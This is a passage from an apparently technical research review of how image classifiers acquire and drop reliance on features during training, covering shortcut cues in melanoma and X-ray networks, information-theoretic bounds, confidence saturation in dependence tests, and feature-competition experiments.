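The number of features a network uses can rise as it learns to extract some and fall as it learns to ignore others. Both can happen at once, so the count shows only the net change. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need features that differ in both complexity and relevance, and would need to measure at every checkpoint whether the network encodes and uses each one. The table shows the expected results if both processes occur.

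| Feature | Example | Encoding | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, relevant | A tint that usually goes with melanoma | High from the start | Rises early |
| Simple, irrelevant | A tint added at random | High at the start | Falls |
| Complex, relevant | Dermoscopic structures | Rises | Rises with it or later |
| Complex, irrelevant | The digit that the outline resembles | Stays low | Stays low |

Probes would measure encoding, and researchers could measure use by changing the tint of a photograph and recording how far the score moves. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends this kind of test for finished models, with a suspected cue changed and the clinical content kept the same. If the random tint lost its effect, the probes would show whether the layers had stopped encoding it or the output had only stopped depending on it. Researchers should report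 the size of the effect in the score's own units, since a feature's share of the total can shrink just because the effects of other features have grown.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *ICON decomposition*. Their method divides the variance of each layer's activations among a list of named concepts and the label, and measures how much remains unexplained. They inserted a picture of a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images and trained ten networks, varying the share of melanomas with the lens from 0% to 90%. The early layers encoded the lens even in the network trained without it. In that network, the lens had faded by the fourth layer before the output, while in a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, it remained prominent up to the output. The network trained without the lens could not have learned that it was useless, so a network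 can ignore a feature without having learned to do so.

They also followed a network that estimates people's ages from brain scans. Early in training, the concepts explained only a small share of the variance in the prediction, and the patient's position in the scanner accounted for most of that share. Later, age explained the most. The network seems to have learned to extract age and ignore position, although position's share might have fallen only because age's share grew. At the end of training, age accounted for about 77% of the variance, and 22% was unexplained by age or any of the 30 other concepts. The unexplained share helps to check how complete a list of concepts is, though it also includes anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

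A network can also appear to ignore features that it still uses. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where 75% of the patients with the condition had a chest drain, compared with 25% of the others. On test images with the opposite pattern, its AUC was only 0.23. They then adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, and the AUC rose to 0.73. They conclude that the network's layers had kept diagnostic features. The result implies the stronger conclusion that the final score itself still varied with the disease among patients with the same drain status, because the adjustment used only that score and the presence of a drain.

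### What pretraining favours

Later studies confirm that the starting weights can affect which features a medical network relies on, but pretraining does not consistently favour clinical features. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared ImageNet weights with weights from RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. They added a false clue, such as a small text tag, to some of the positive training images, then tested the networks on images where only the negative cases had it. On ordinary test images, both kinds of network performed about equally well. In the reversed test on CT scans, as the tag became more common in training, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 with ImageNet weights but only to 0.22 with RadImageNet weights.

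Starting from random weights gave no clear protection. On X-rays, networks trained from scratch seemed to resist the false clues mainly because they tended to predict the more common negative class for every image. On CT scans, where the classes were balanced, they did about as badly as the networks that started with ImageNet weights.

Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that letters help identify some ImageNet categories, such as computer keyboards, so the pretrained weights already respond to text. The melanoma network's early response to colourful patches may have a similar cause. Penzel and Denzler found that networks with ImageNet weights were more sensitive to the patches than networks trained only on lesion images without them.

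The same mechanism can also favour the intended feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs in which a network trained from scratch depended on a planted shortcut, while a pretrained one depended more on the animal. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the pretrained network could already tell them apart. ImageNet has no comparable categories for skin lesions, but edges and colours help in recognising almost anything. This might explain why the pretrained melanoma network used borders rather than dermoscopic structures, though nobody has tested this.

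Pretraining may matter less for broader kinds of feature. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed colour, shape or texture in test images and measured how much accuracy fell. On five medical data sets, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch relied on these features to broadly similar degrees, although pretraining increased reliance on shape for blood cells and on texture for tissue samples. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, as both melanoma networks did. These categories are too coarse to distinguish a lesion's border from its dermoscopic structures.

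Pretraining on skin lesions does not remove the problem either. *From What to How* (2025) describes a melanoma classifier built on a network pretrained on lesion images. When the researchers made the test images redder, the share of melanomas it recognised fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they added altered images to the training data, the same colour change lowered the share of melanomas recognised by only about 5 percentage points.

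## What a count of used features says about information

Penzel and colleagues reason from compression to feature usage, but they also interpret a falling number of used features as compression. To check this interpretation, we need to know how a prediction's dependence on one feature relates to I(X;T), the information that a whole layer holds about the input. The layer must hold some information about the input if the prediction uses the feature, but it can still hold almost any amount if the prediction doesn't.

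### Information beyond the label

The network computes a layer T from the input X alone, so anyone who knows X learns nothing more about T from the label Y. T therefore shares as many bits with X and Y together as with X alone. We can count the same bits in another order, starting with what T reveals about the label and adding what it reveals about the input to someone who already knows the label:

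I(X;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y)

In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) derives this identity and trains networks to keep the last term small. Kawaguchi and colleagues call that term superfluous information. In the coin network, a layer that holds both flips has 1 bit about the label and 1 superfluous bit, while a layer that holds only A has no superfluous information.

The superfluous part of I(X;T) can fall to zero while the layer keeps its information about the label, but the total cannot. With two labels, I(Y;T) is at most 1 bit, so any large change in I(X;T) must come mostly from the superfluous part.

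This part also matters for generalisation. For a layer whose weights do not depend on the n training examples, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that the gap between training error and true error is at most of the order of

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n)

If the network learned the layer from the same examples, they have to add the information that the layer's weights hold about those examples.

### A lower limit from each used feature

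Let F be a human-defined feature and P the network's prediction. Among inputs with the same label, F can affect the layer only through the input, and the layer is the only route to the prediction. By the data processing inequality, applied within each label and averaged,

I(F;P|Y) ≤ I(F;T|Y) ≤ I(X;T|Y)

The bound and the worked examples below are original to this report. The bound also applies to the patient's age, because the network's only input is the photograph. In networks with connections that skip layers, T must be a point that every path from input to output passes through, such as the last hidden layer.

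Achille and Soatto (2017) prove the closest published result in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. It concerns a nuisance, which is a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label. If a layer keeps all the information about the label, its information about the nuisance is at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y), which for such a layer equals the superfluous information.

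The dependence tests check the quantity on the left of the inequality. If a test correctly finds that a network uses asymmetry, the layer must hold information beyond the diagnosis. So if a layer held no superfluous information, the tests would find no used features, even among those that determine the label. At the ideal endpoint in information bottleneck theory, the count is therefore zero. The toy network, which ended with two used inputs, still held superfluous information about both.

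The lower limit can be far below the actual value. If several features are independent of each other within each label, the sum of their separate dependences is still at most I(X;T|Y). The toy network used at least 24 noise inputs at the start of training, according to the vote. A correlation of 0.1 with the output corresponds to about 0.007 bits, so 24 such inputs give a lower limit of less than 0.2 bits. A layer that gave each of the 1,000 test examples its own activations would hold about 10 bits, and for continuous inputs the total is generally infinite. Losing all 24 dependences would reduce the lower limit by less than 0.2 bits and might leave the total unchanged.

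### Fewer features with more information

The number of used features can even fall while the information rises. Suppose an input has four independent fair bits, where one is the label and the other three are irrelevant. The layer always holds the label, and the table shows some examples of what else it might hold. In the first row, noise inside the network flips each irrelevant bit with a probability of 25% before it reaches the layer. Each noisy bit carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits of information, so the three together carry 0.57 bits.

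| What the layer holds besides the label | Irrelevant bits that the tests can detect | Superfluous information | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits, each flipped 25% of the time | 3 | 0.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
| The majority value of the three bits | 3 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One of the three bits, exactly | 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Whether the number of ones among the three is odd | 0 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

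The output could be a score that adds 0.7 for a positive label and small amounts for the rest, such as 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07 for the three noisy bits. A threshold of 0.5 then gives perfect accuracy in every row, and the score preserves all the information in the layer. If training takes the network from the first row to the third, the count of used features falls from three to one while the information rises by 0.43 bits.

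The example in the second row works without noise. A majority vote of three bits matches each bit 75% of the time, so all three pass the test, but the vote carries only 1 bit of information. In the last row, no single bit gives any information about the layer, so tests of one feature at a time detect none of the bits.

Conversely, a network that goes from the third row to the first uses more features but holds less information. So the rising count in the melanoma networks is not evidence against compression, just as the falling count in the toy network is not evidence for it.

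If the features together determine the whole input, as the 100 toy inputs do, then their joint dependence on the layer, given the label, equals the superfluous information. But nobody can reliably estimate a joint dependence on 100 variables from 1,000 examples without strong assumptions.

### Predictions that match the label

The tests have another problem, which would remain even if researchers measured every dependence exactly. A feature cannot share more information with the prediction than the prediction has left once the label is fixed:

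I(F;P|Y) ≤ H(P|Y)

Suppose a network outputs only a class, without a confidence score. If it is wrong 10% of the time, then among inputs with the same label, a feature can share at most 0.47 bits of information with the network's output. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.08 bits. If the network makes no errors, the limit is zero, so no feature passes the test, even one the network relies on completely.

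*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) uses a task that illustrates this. The network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of the left and right targets. It must choose the side whose target matches the board's dominant colour. The targets are arranged at random, so the correct side is independent of the dominant colour. A perfect network needs the dominant colour for every decision, since changing it always reverses the answer. Yet the answer never varies among trials with the same correct side, so a dependence test on those trials would indicate that the network does not use the dominant colour.

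A feature that equals the label also goes undetected, as in the coin network, but because the feature itself is constant within each label.

Many features lie between these cases. Suppose F is a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1, and the label is positive when F is above zero. The network uses nothing but F, and its probability for the positive class is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−wF))

Here wF is the logit, the raw score that the network converts to a probability. Accuracy is 100% for any positive w. A larger w makes the network more confident but doesn't change its answers or the feature it uses. The table gives the correlation between F and P among examples with the same label.

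| w | Share of positive cases with P above 0.99 | Correlation of F with P within a label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 0.03 |

With 1,000 examples, a correlation must reach about 0.08 to be significant, so a correlation test would detect F easily at w = 10, about half the time at w = 1,000 and rarely at w = 10,000. A test that uses only the order of the probabilities would work at larger values of w, but rounding limits it. In the usual 32-bit format, a probability with a logit above about 17 is rounded to exactly 1, which already happens to about 83% of the positive cases at w = 100.

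This explains why the box-and-cross test worked on a network that made no errors. Reimers and colleagues' network returned an unbounded number rather than a probability, so its output could not saturate. Penzel and colleagues' toy and digit networks ended with softmax, which converts logits to probabilities.

The 2021 study of skin lesion classifiers includes a mild real case of this problem. Reimers and colleagues ran HSIC tests of whether a classifier used the digit that a lesion's outline resembles, and they starred two of the results because the labels already explained all the observed variance. Both results count as "not used", but "not testable" would be more accurate, because a test cannot find dependence without variation. The missing variation could have been in the feature rather than the prediction. The other two tests were also negative, so counting these results as "not used"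 did not change the outcome of the vote.

### How growing confidence can lower the count

Confidence can change the count most when features overlap. Suppose the network still uses only F, but 19 other features are each a multiple of F plus independent noise, with a correlation of 0.2 with F within a label. Each one's correlation with P is then 0.2 times the value in the table. At w = 10 this is 0.15, so nearly all 20 features pass. At w = 100 it is 0.05, so most of the 19 fail and the count drops towards one. The network seems to concentrate on a relevant feature, though only its confidence has changed.

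Something like this could have happened with the handwritten digits. Their 20 distance features overlap heavily, and the drop in usage coincided with a rise in accuracy. The toy results are harder to explain this way, because most of the narrowing happened while the network was still wrong in about 13% of cases. In such a network, greater confidence can make a noise input easier to detect if the input accounts for some of the errors. The two useful toy inputs also stayed detectable to the end, so the tests had not lost all their sensitivity. Saturation would lower the count, so it cannot explain the rise in the melanoma networks.

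Researchers could check for this effect in several ways:

- **Logits.** They could run the tests on logits instead of probabilities. In the example, F's correlation with the logit is 1.00 at every w. Penzel and colleagues already computed logits to plot the toy network's boundary.
- **Matched confidence.** They could divide all the logits at each checkpoint by one number, chosen so that average confidence is the same throughout training. Testing only the images that received similar scores would be a mistake. Features affect the score, so fixing it can make independent features dependent, just as fixing the sum of two coin flips does.
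- **Effect sizes.** They could report how strong each dependence is. The partial correlation in the 2021 study gives the share of the prediction's variance that a feature explains linearly once the label is fixed. A plot of that share through training would distinguish a feature that fades gradually from one that hovers around the threshold.
- **Interventions.** They could replace F with a value on the other side of zero, which reverses the answer at every w. The change must be large enough to cross the boundary. At w = 10,000, a tiny nudge would visibly affect fewer than one in 1,000 cases.

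### The case for calling it compression

Penzel and colleagues are right that the theory predicts concentration if compression occurs. Achille and Soatto prove that, among layers that keep all the label information, those with the least information about the input are exactly those least sensitive to nuisances. Training that moves a layer towards this ideal must therefore eventually remove its dependence on irrelevant inputs.

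The converse fails for a list of named features because the proof requires a layer to be insensitive to every possible nuisance. Achille and Soatto show that some nuisance always accounts for essentially all of a layer's superfluous information, but they construct it mathematically, and it need not match anything that people have named. A melanoma network could be insensitive to all the control features and still hold many superfluous bits about skin texture or lighting.

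The toy network's boundary is evidence that does not depend on the tests. It began to bend around the two relevant inputs when accuracy rose above the linear level, so the network had learned a better rule rather than just becoming more confident. But the plot cannot show that the network discarded the noise inputs, because it projects all 100 inputs onto the two directions in which the data vary most, which are the relevant ones.

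Kleinman and colleagues provide better evidence that networks can discard a named feature. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on photographs of ten kinds of object, but asked only whether the object's class number was even or odd. They then measured how much the last hidden layer revealed about the exact class. Their measure, usable information, is the entropy of the feature minus the prediction error, in bits, of a small decoder network:

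I_u(T;F) = H(F) − (decoder's error)

The exact class has an entropy of 3.3 bits, but the task needs only 1 of them. Usable information about the class rose at first, then fell around epoch 100 until all that remained was whether the class number was even or odd. This is the loss that Penzel and colleagues hoped to find, measured in bits. Usable information is a lower limit on mutual information, so the rest of the information about the class may have become harder to extract rather than disappeared.

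The loss of extra information also depended on how Kleinman and colleagues trained the network. It did not occur with batches of more than 128 images, or when the steps were a tenth of the original size. With these small steps, the network kept the extra information and still reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 96.5% and 96.8% in two runs that discarded it. On a related task with 100 classes in 20 groups, the layer ended with little extra information, but the amount did not visibly rise and then fall during training.

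Starting weights also mattered. In the checkerboard task, small networks that started from random weights ended with almost no usable information about colour in their last layer. When Kleinman and colleagues trained the networks to output the colour before training them to output the side, some colour information remained at the end. Longer pretraining left more of it and made the networks generalise worse. A pretrained network may therefore keep superfluous information that a network trained from scratch would lack, even if both use the same number of listed features.

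## Editing hair colour in a photograph after every training epoch

Penzel and Denzler edit one property of a single photograph, rather than comparing different images as the dependence tests do, and record how a network's output changes. They did this after every training epoch for networks that classify faces as young or old, turning the same person's hair grey each time. In several networks, reliance on hair colour faded and came back, even late in training. This happened even in networks that never misclassified the unedited photograph.

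### Turning hair grey in small steps

The image editor is a diffusion model, a program that makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. At each pass, it estimates the remaining noise both with a written instruction, such as "change the hair to gray-white color", and without one. It then combines the two estimates:

combined = without + s × (with − without)

A larger s makes the edited picture follow the instruction more closely. Penzel and Denzler raised s in steps from 1.05 to 9.75, producing pictures with increasingly grey hair. At higher values, the editor also made unwanted changes.

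They then ran every picture through the network. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the change in output per step:

(1/n) Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

Here Iₓ is the picture at step x, F(Iₓ) is the network's output for it, and n is the number of pictures. The slope ∇ₓ is how fast the output is changing, estimated from neighbouring pictures. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step.

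Comparing only the first and last pictures would miss some effects. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. An age classifier's output might shift towards "old" when the hair is grey and back towards "young" when it is white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blond. If the probability of "young" runs 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, the first and last values are equal, but the output changes by an average of 0.25 per step.

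The score depends on how finely the experimenter divides the edit, because doubling the number of steps roughly halves each change. It also adds up movement in both directions, so an output that moves back and forth can score as high as one that switches classes.

### A test that ignores size

Random noise in the outputs can also produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore test whether the outputs follow the order of the edits. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recompute the score each time, and call the result significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a score as extreme as the original.

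If six outputs rise by 0.01 at each step, shuffling them usually makes the average step larger, because it puts distant values next to each other. Of the 720 possible orders, only the rising one and the falling one have an average step as small as 0.01, so the p-value is 2/720, or about 0.003. The p-value would be the same if the outputs rose by 0.0001 per step.

The test detects an orderly response of any size. A network's output usually changes smoothly as a picture changes, so almost any gradual edit can pass the test.

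### Cats and dogs with telltale fur

Penzel and Denzler checked the method on their three cat and dog networks. They had deliberately biased two of these by training them on photographs where fur colour showed whether the animal was a cat or a dog. For the test, they took a photograph of a light-furred dog and darkened either its fur or the background. The table lists the networks' accuracies and the scores for this dog.

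| Training photographs | Accuracy on similar photographs | Accuracy on the opposite split | Score for fur | Score for background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 91% | – | 0.0099 | 0.00060 |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 94% | 46% | 0.0109 | 0.00006 |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 93% | 48% | 0.0110 | 0.00013 |

A network that relied only on fur colour would misclassify almost every animal in the opposite split, while one that did not use fur colour would keep its accuracy above 90%. The accuracies of 46% and 48% therefore suggest that the biased networks relied heavily on fur colour but still used other features of the animals. Darkening the dog's fur in the photograph reversed both biased networks' predictions, so fur colour was decisive for that image.

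The unbiased network, which was trained on the mixture, kept answering "dog", yet its fur score was almost as high. The fur edit had 92 pictures, so an output that moved steadily from 0 to 1 would score about 1/91, or 0.011. An output that moved in one direction without crossing 0.5 could score at most about half that, so the unbiased network's output must have gone back and forth. For a single photograph, readers therefore need the curve of outputs to interpret the score. The difference between the networks was clearer in averages over all the test photographs, where the biased networks' fur scores were two to four times as high as the unbiased network's.

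All six results in the table were statistically significant, including the background score of 0.00006, which amounts to a total change of about half a percentage point over the whole edit. The fur edit changed the outputs at least 16 times as much as the background edit did, but someone who only counted significant results would conclude just that all three networks used both properties.

The background scores also conflict with the dependence tests, which had indicated that only the two biased networks used background brightness. In this photograph, editing the background affected the unbiased network most. One photograph cannot overturn a test on the whole data set, but the conflict is a reason not to treat either result as settled.

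Penzel and Denzler also tested how well their score and heat maps of important pixels predicted whether an edit would change a network's output. For the biased cat and dog networks, their score was right 82% to 84% of the time, while no heat map method reached 68%. But the task favours their score because they compute it from the network's outputs during that same edit.

### Edits that change something else

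An edit is good evidence about how a network uses hair colour only if it changes nothing but hair colour. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that photographs and their labels do not determine what an edited image should look like, even together with a graph of which properties cause which. In their example, most of the older people in a collection of faces are men, so an editor trained on those faces may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older.

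The same could happen with grey hair. If most grey-haired people in the editor's training pictures were old, the editor might add wrinkles along with the grey, and an age classifier might respond to the wrinkles. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this limitation and recommend looking at the edited pictures. Visual inspection catches obvious failures, but a network may respond to changes too faint for people to notice.

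When Penzel and Denzler asked the editor to change only the background of other photographs, it sometimes made obvious mistakes, changing the animal's fur or replacing the animal altogether. For a larger set of background tests, they instead used a simple filter that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges. But at the filter's strongest settings, the unbiased network classified some dogs as cats, possibly because the filter also affected the animals.

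### Pasting patches next to melanomas

For skin lesions, Penzel and Denzler cut colourful patches out of photographs of children's moles and pasted them into photographs of melanomas instead of using the editor. They raised the opacity of the patch from 0 to 1 in steps. Only the patch changes between these versions, whereas in the dependence tests the skin and the camera also vary.

They tested finished models of four architectures, each fine-tuned from ImageNet weights on two versions of the training data. Half of the harmless moles had patches next to them in one version, and none did in the other.

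| Architecture | Patch score, trained with patches | Patch score, trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.0052 | 0.00001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Every architecture learned to rely on the patches when they predicted the label. In the three convolutional networks, which are built from small sliding filters, the patch on average changed the answer from melanoma to harmless mole. It did not in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares and learns how to combine information from all of them.

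Accuracy was a much weaker sign of the problem. The networks trained with patches lost only 4 to 8 percentage points on test images without patches. Neither set of test images contained melanomas with patches, so accuracy on them could not reveal the most dangerous error. The edit produced images of this kind.

These results show that a lesion classifier can learn to depend on the patches themselves. The melanoma networks tracked in 2022 trained on a different selection of images, so they may not have learned the same dependence. The edits were also made only after training had ended, so they don't show when the dependence developed.

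### Sixteen networks and one young face

For the training study, Penzel and Denzler used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "young" and "gray hair". Grey hair is less common among the people labelled young, so a good classifier of "young" should learn to use hair colour. They trained eight architectures for 100 epochs, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. Before training and after every epoch, they tested each network on the same series of edits to a photograph of one young person in the test set, which changed the hair from black to grey.

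The table shows five of the eight architectures. A flip means the predicted class changed at some point during the edit, and the maximum is 101 flips, one for each checkpoint. The scores are averages over training, and the hair-colour edits use a different step size from the fur edits, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

| Architecture | Starting weights | Final accuracy | Average score | Checkpoints with a flip |
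|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.4% | 0.020 | 55 |
| | Random | 84.4% | 0.004 | 10 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 0.032 | 86 |
| | Random | 84.2% | 0.003 | 5 |
| ConvMixer | ImageNet | 86.1% | 0.015 | 32 |
| | Random | 81.5% | 0.011 | 49 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.5% | 0.018 | 54 |
| | Random | 72.5% | 0.009 | 55 |
| Swin-S | ImageNet | 85.7% | 0.023 | 67 |
| | Random | 50.3% | 0.00001 | 0 |

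The pretrained version had the higher average score in all eight architectures. ResNet18's pretrained version scored five times as high as the other, and accuracy explains little of that gap because the two versions' accuracies were one percentage point apart. The Swin transformer trained from random weights never learned the task. Its accuracy stayed at chance and its output barely depended on the photograph, yet the shuffle test gave a significant result for hair colour at 19 of its 101 checkpoints.

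Networks with higher scores generally flipped more often, partly because an output has to move to cross the threshold. ConvMixer is an exception, because with random weights it had the lower score but more flips. An output that starts close to the threshold can cross it after a small change.

### Forgetting hair colour or becoming more confident

The score fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch, most visibly in the pretrained DenseNet121. At some checkpoints, greying the hair changed that network's prediction to "old", and at others the edit had much less effect. Penzel and Denzler describe this as locally "forgetting" the property. Both DenseNets classified the unedited photograph correctly after every epoch, so mistakes on the original image cannot explain the fluctuations.

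Changes in confidence might explain them, though, just as they might explain a falling count of used features. Suppose that greying the hair always lowers the logit for "young" by 3. If the logit starts at 2, the probability of "young" falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and the prediction flips. If training has raised the starting logit to 7, the same edit lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.98. The network classifies the original photograph correctly in both cases, and the edit lowers the logit by the same amount, but the drop in probability is 36 times smaller in the second case.

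If Penzel and Denzler computed the face scores from probabilities, as they did for cats and dogs, some of the "forgetting" could be of this kind, and one could again check this with logits. The distinction may not matter to a user of the network, because either way the edit no longer changes the answer for that photograph.

The results also depend on the face. Penzel and Denzler repeated the study with a second young person, who had blond hair and visible makeup. Greying the hair had almost no effect on most of the networks at any point in training, and the difference between pretrained and random weights nearly disappeared. Penzel and Denzler suggest that makeup, which is strongly associated with the label "young" in CelebA, outweighed hair colour. Going from blond to grey is also a smaller visual change than going from black to grey. The comparison of starting weights therefore rests largely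 on one photograph, which is not enough to show how a network responds to faces in general.

### Steady counts and unsteady reliance

For the first face, the network's reliance on grey hair did not persist, although Penzel and colleagues had concluded that networks focus on relevant features as training progresses. Grey hair is relevant to the label, so if that focus increased steadily, we would expect reliance on it to grow and then persist.

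Their conclusion concerns dependence across a whole test set, so this does not refute it. Suppose a network relies on hair colour for half of the photographs at every epoch, but for a different half each time. A dependence test could find that the network uses hair colour throughout training, even though the score for any one face rises and falls. If instead the effect weakens for most faces at the same epochs, the network as a whole is not concentrating steadily. Averaging the score over many photographs at each checkpoint would distinguish these cases, provided someone checks the edits.

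Averages across examples can settle early in training. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs on text in which the attribution of predictions to parts of the input became stable by the third epoch, and accuracy changed little afterwards. Single examples could still have fluctuated widely, and attribution is a different measure from the effect of an edit.

A yes-or-no count can also hide fluctuations. The pretrained DenseNet121 passed the shuffle test for hair colour at all 101 checkpoints, so a plot of significant results would be a flat line. A single checkpoint is unreliable too, because it may fall on a peak or a trough. Some melanoma networks ended training with different medical features, and researchers should check that such a difference holds across many neighbouring checkpoints before attributing it to pretraining.

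## Which feature wins when several predict the label

Grey hair and makeup both help predict whether CelebA labels a person as young, but nobody controlled how reliable or noticeable either feature was. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built data sets that let them control both properties. They found that a network may rely on the feature that is easier to extract, even if another predicts the label better.

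### An easy feature and a hard one

Each input in their simplest task is a list of 32 zeros and ones. One half contains an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can compute, and the other half contains a hard feature, which is whether two particular entries differ. No weighted sum of those two entries can compute the hard feature, so the network first has to combine them in a hidden layer.

To generate each example, Hermann and Lampinen chose a label and gave each feature a value that matched it with a set probability, called the feature's predictivity. They kept the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5, which gives no information about the label, to 1. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples. To measure how well a network encoded each feature, they trained a linear probe to read the feature from the last hidden layer. To measure how much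 the network used each feature, they tested it on inputs where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

In one set of five runs, the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.65. Before training, the decoder could read it correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but could not read the hard feature. The networks learned the easy feature first, and both its decodability and its use rose sharply. As they learned the hard feature, both measures fell for the easy feature, though not to chance. At the end, the hard feature's decodability and use were still below 80%.

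The best possible classifier would always give the same answer as the hard feature, because that feature is more likely to be right when the two disagree. The easy feature would still affect its confidence, because the answer is right 94% of the time when the features agree and 83% when they disagree. Some remaining dependence on the easy feature is therefore not a mistake.

The fall in the easy feature's use is more convincing than a falling count of used features, because growing confidence alone doesn't change the network's answers or what a decoder can read from the hidden layer. Random batches didn't cause the fall either, since every training step used all 256 examples.

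With the easy feature's predictivity raised to 0.8, the outcome reversed. The networks preferred the easy feature, although the hard feature would have given more correct answers. The hard feature also became difficult to decode, and more powerful decoders, with a hidden layer and 2,048 training examples, recovered it only slightly better.

Hermann and Lampinen found similar competition in images that combined a shape, a texture and a colour. In an untrained AlexNet, a linear decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, while shape was harder to read and texture harder still. Training the network to classify one property made that property easier to decode, unless the decoder could already read it perfectly. The other two became harder to decode, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

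They then made two properties equally good predictors of the label, so the networks needed only one. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less favoured property became harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn simple functions first, or to prefer them, but researchers disagree about how to define "simple". In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) instead use the term availability for how easily a network can extract and use a feature. In one set of experiments, they made a feature more available by enlarging it in the input. A network could then rely mainly on this feature even when a smaller one predicted the label better.

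Each network was compared with the best possible classifier, because relying somewhat on the less predictive feature can be correct. Linear networks relied on that feature about as much as the best classifier did. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on it too much, and adding layers made this worse. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image classifier relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was more informative.

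Several later studies have found that networks learn easier features first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes a small network trained on handwritten digits with an added shortcut, such as a colour that predicts the digit. Early in training, the network did better on the shortcut than on the digit, but not later. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found that simple image classifiers first rely on correlations between pairs of pixels and later use edges.

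However, the network does not always switch to the more predictive feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on textures used a few coarse patterns, although the many fine patterns predicted the label better.

Researchers also disagree about how completely an easy feature can keep a network from using a hard one. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half alone predicted the label perfectly. They found that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and treats the top-ranked components of a trained network as its most important features. It concludes that networks generally do respond to the photographs. Both findings could be correct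 if the networks encode the photographs but the digits determine the output.

Which feature wins also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a faster optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon rescales each update so that all its directions have equal strength. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

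To test this in a nonlinear network, they added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position identified the digit. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit and checked whether the network's answer matched the handwriting or the pixel. The network trained with gradient descent relied more on the handwriting, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, it misled the network trained with gradient descent more easily than the one trained with Muon. The sequence in Hermann and Lampinen's runs, one feature and then the other, may therefore be typical of gradient descent but not of every training method.

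### When the network must report both features

An easy feature doesn't have to fade if the network has a separate output for it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to output both an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to output both with perfect accuracy on new examples.

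*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. By the end of training, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

This suggests that the easy feature declined in the 2020 runs because the two features competed to predict the same label. It also shows that a feature's share of the variance is a poor measure of how much the network uses it, since the network relied fully on each feature for that feature's own output. Part of the difference in variance came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first.

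### The shortest description of the labels

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features with the minimum description length principle, which favours whatever explanation allows the shortest description of the data. Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who already has the inputs. One way is to send a predictor p first, followed by the extra information needed to recover the labels from its predictions. The total length in bits is

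L(p) + N × average of [−log₂ p(y|x)]

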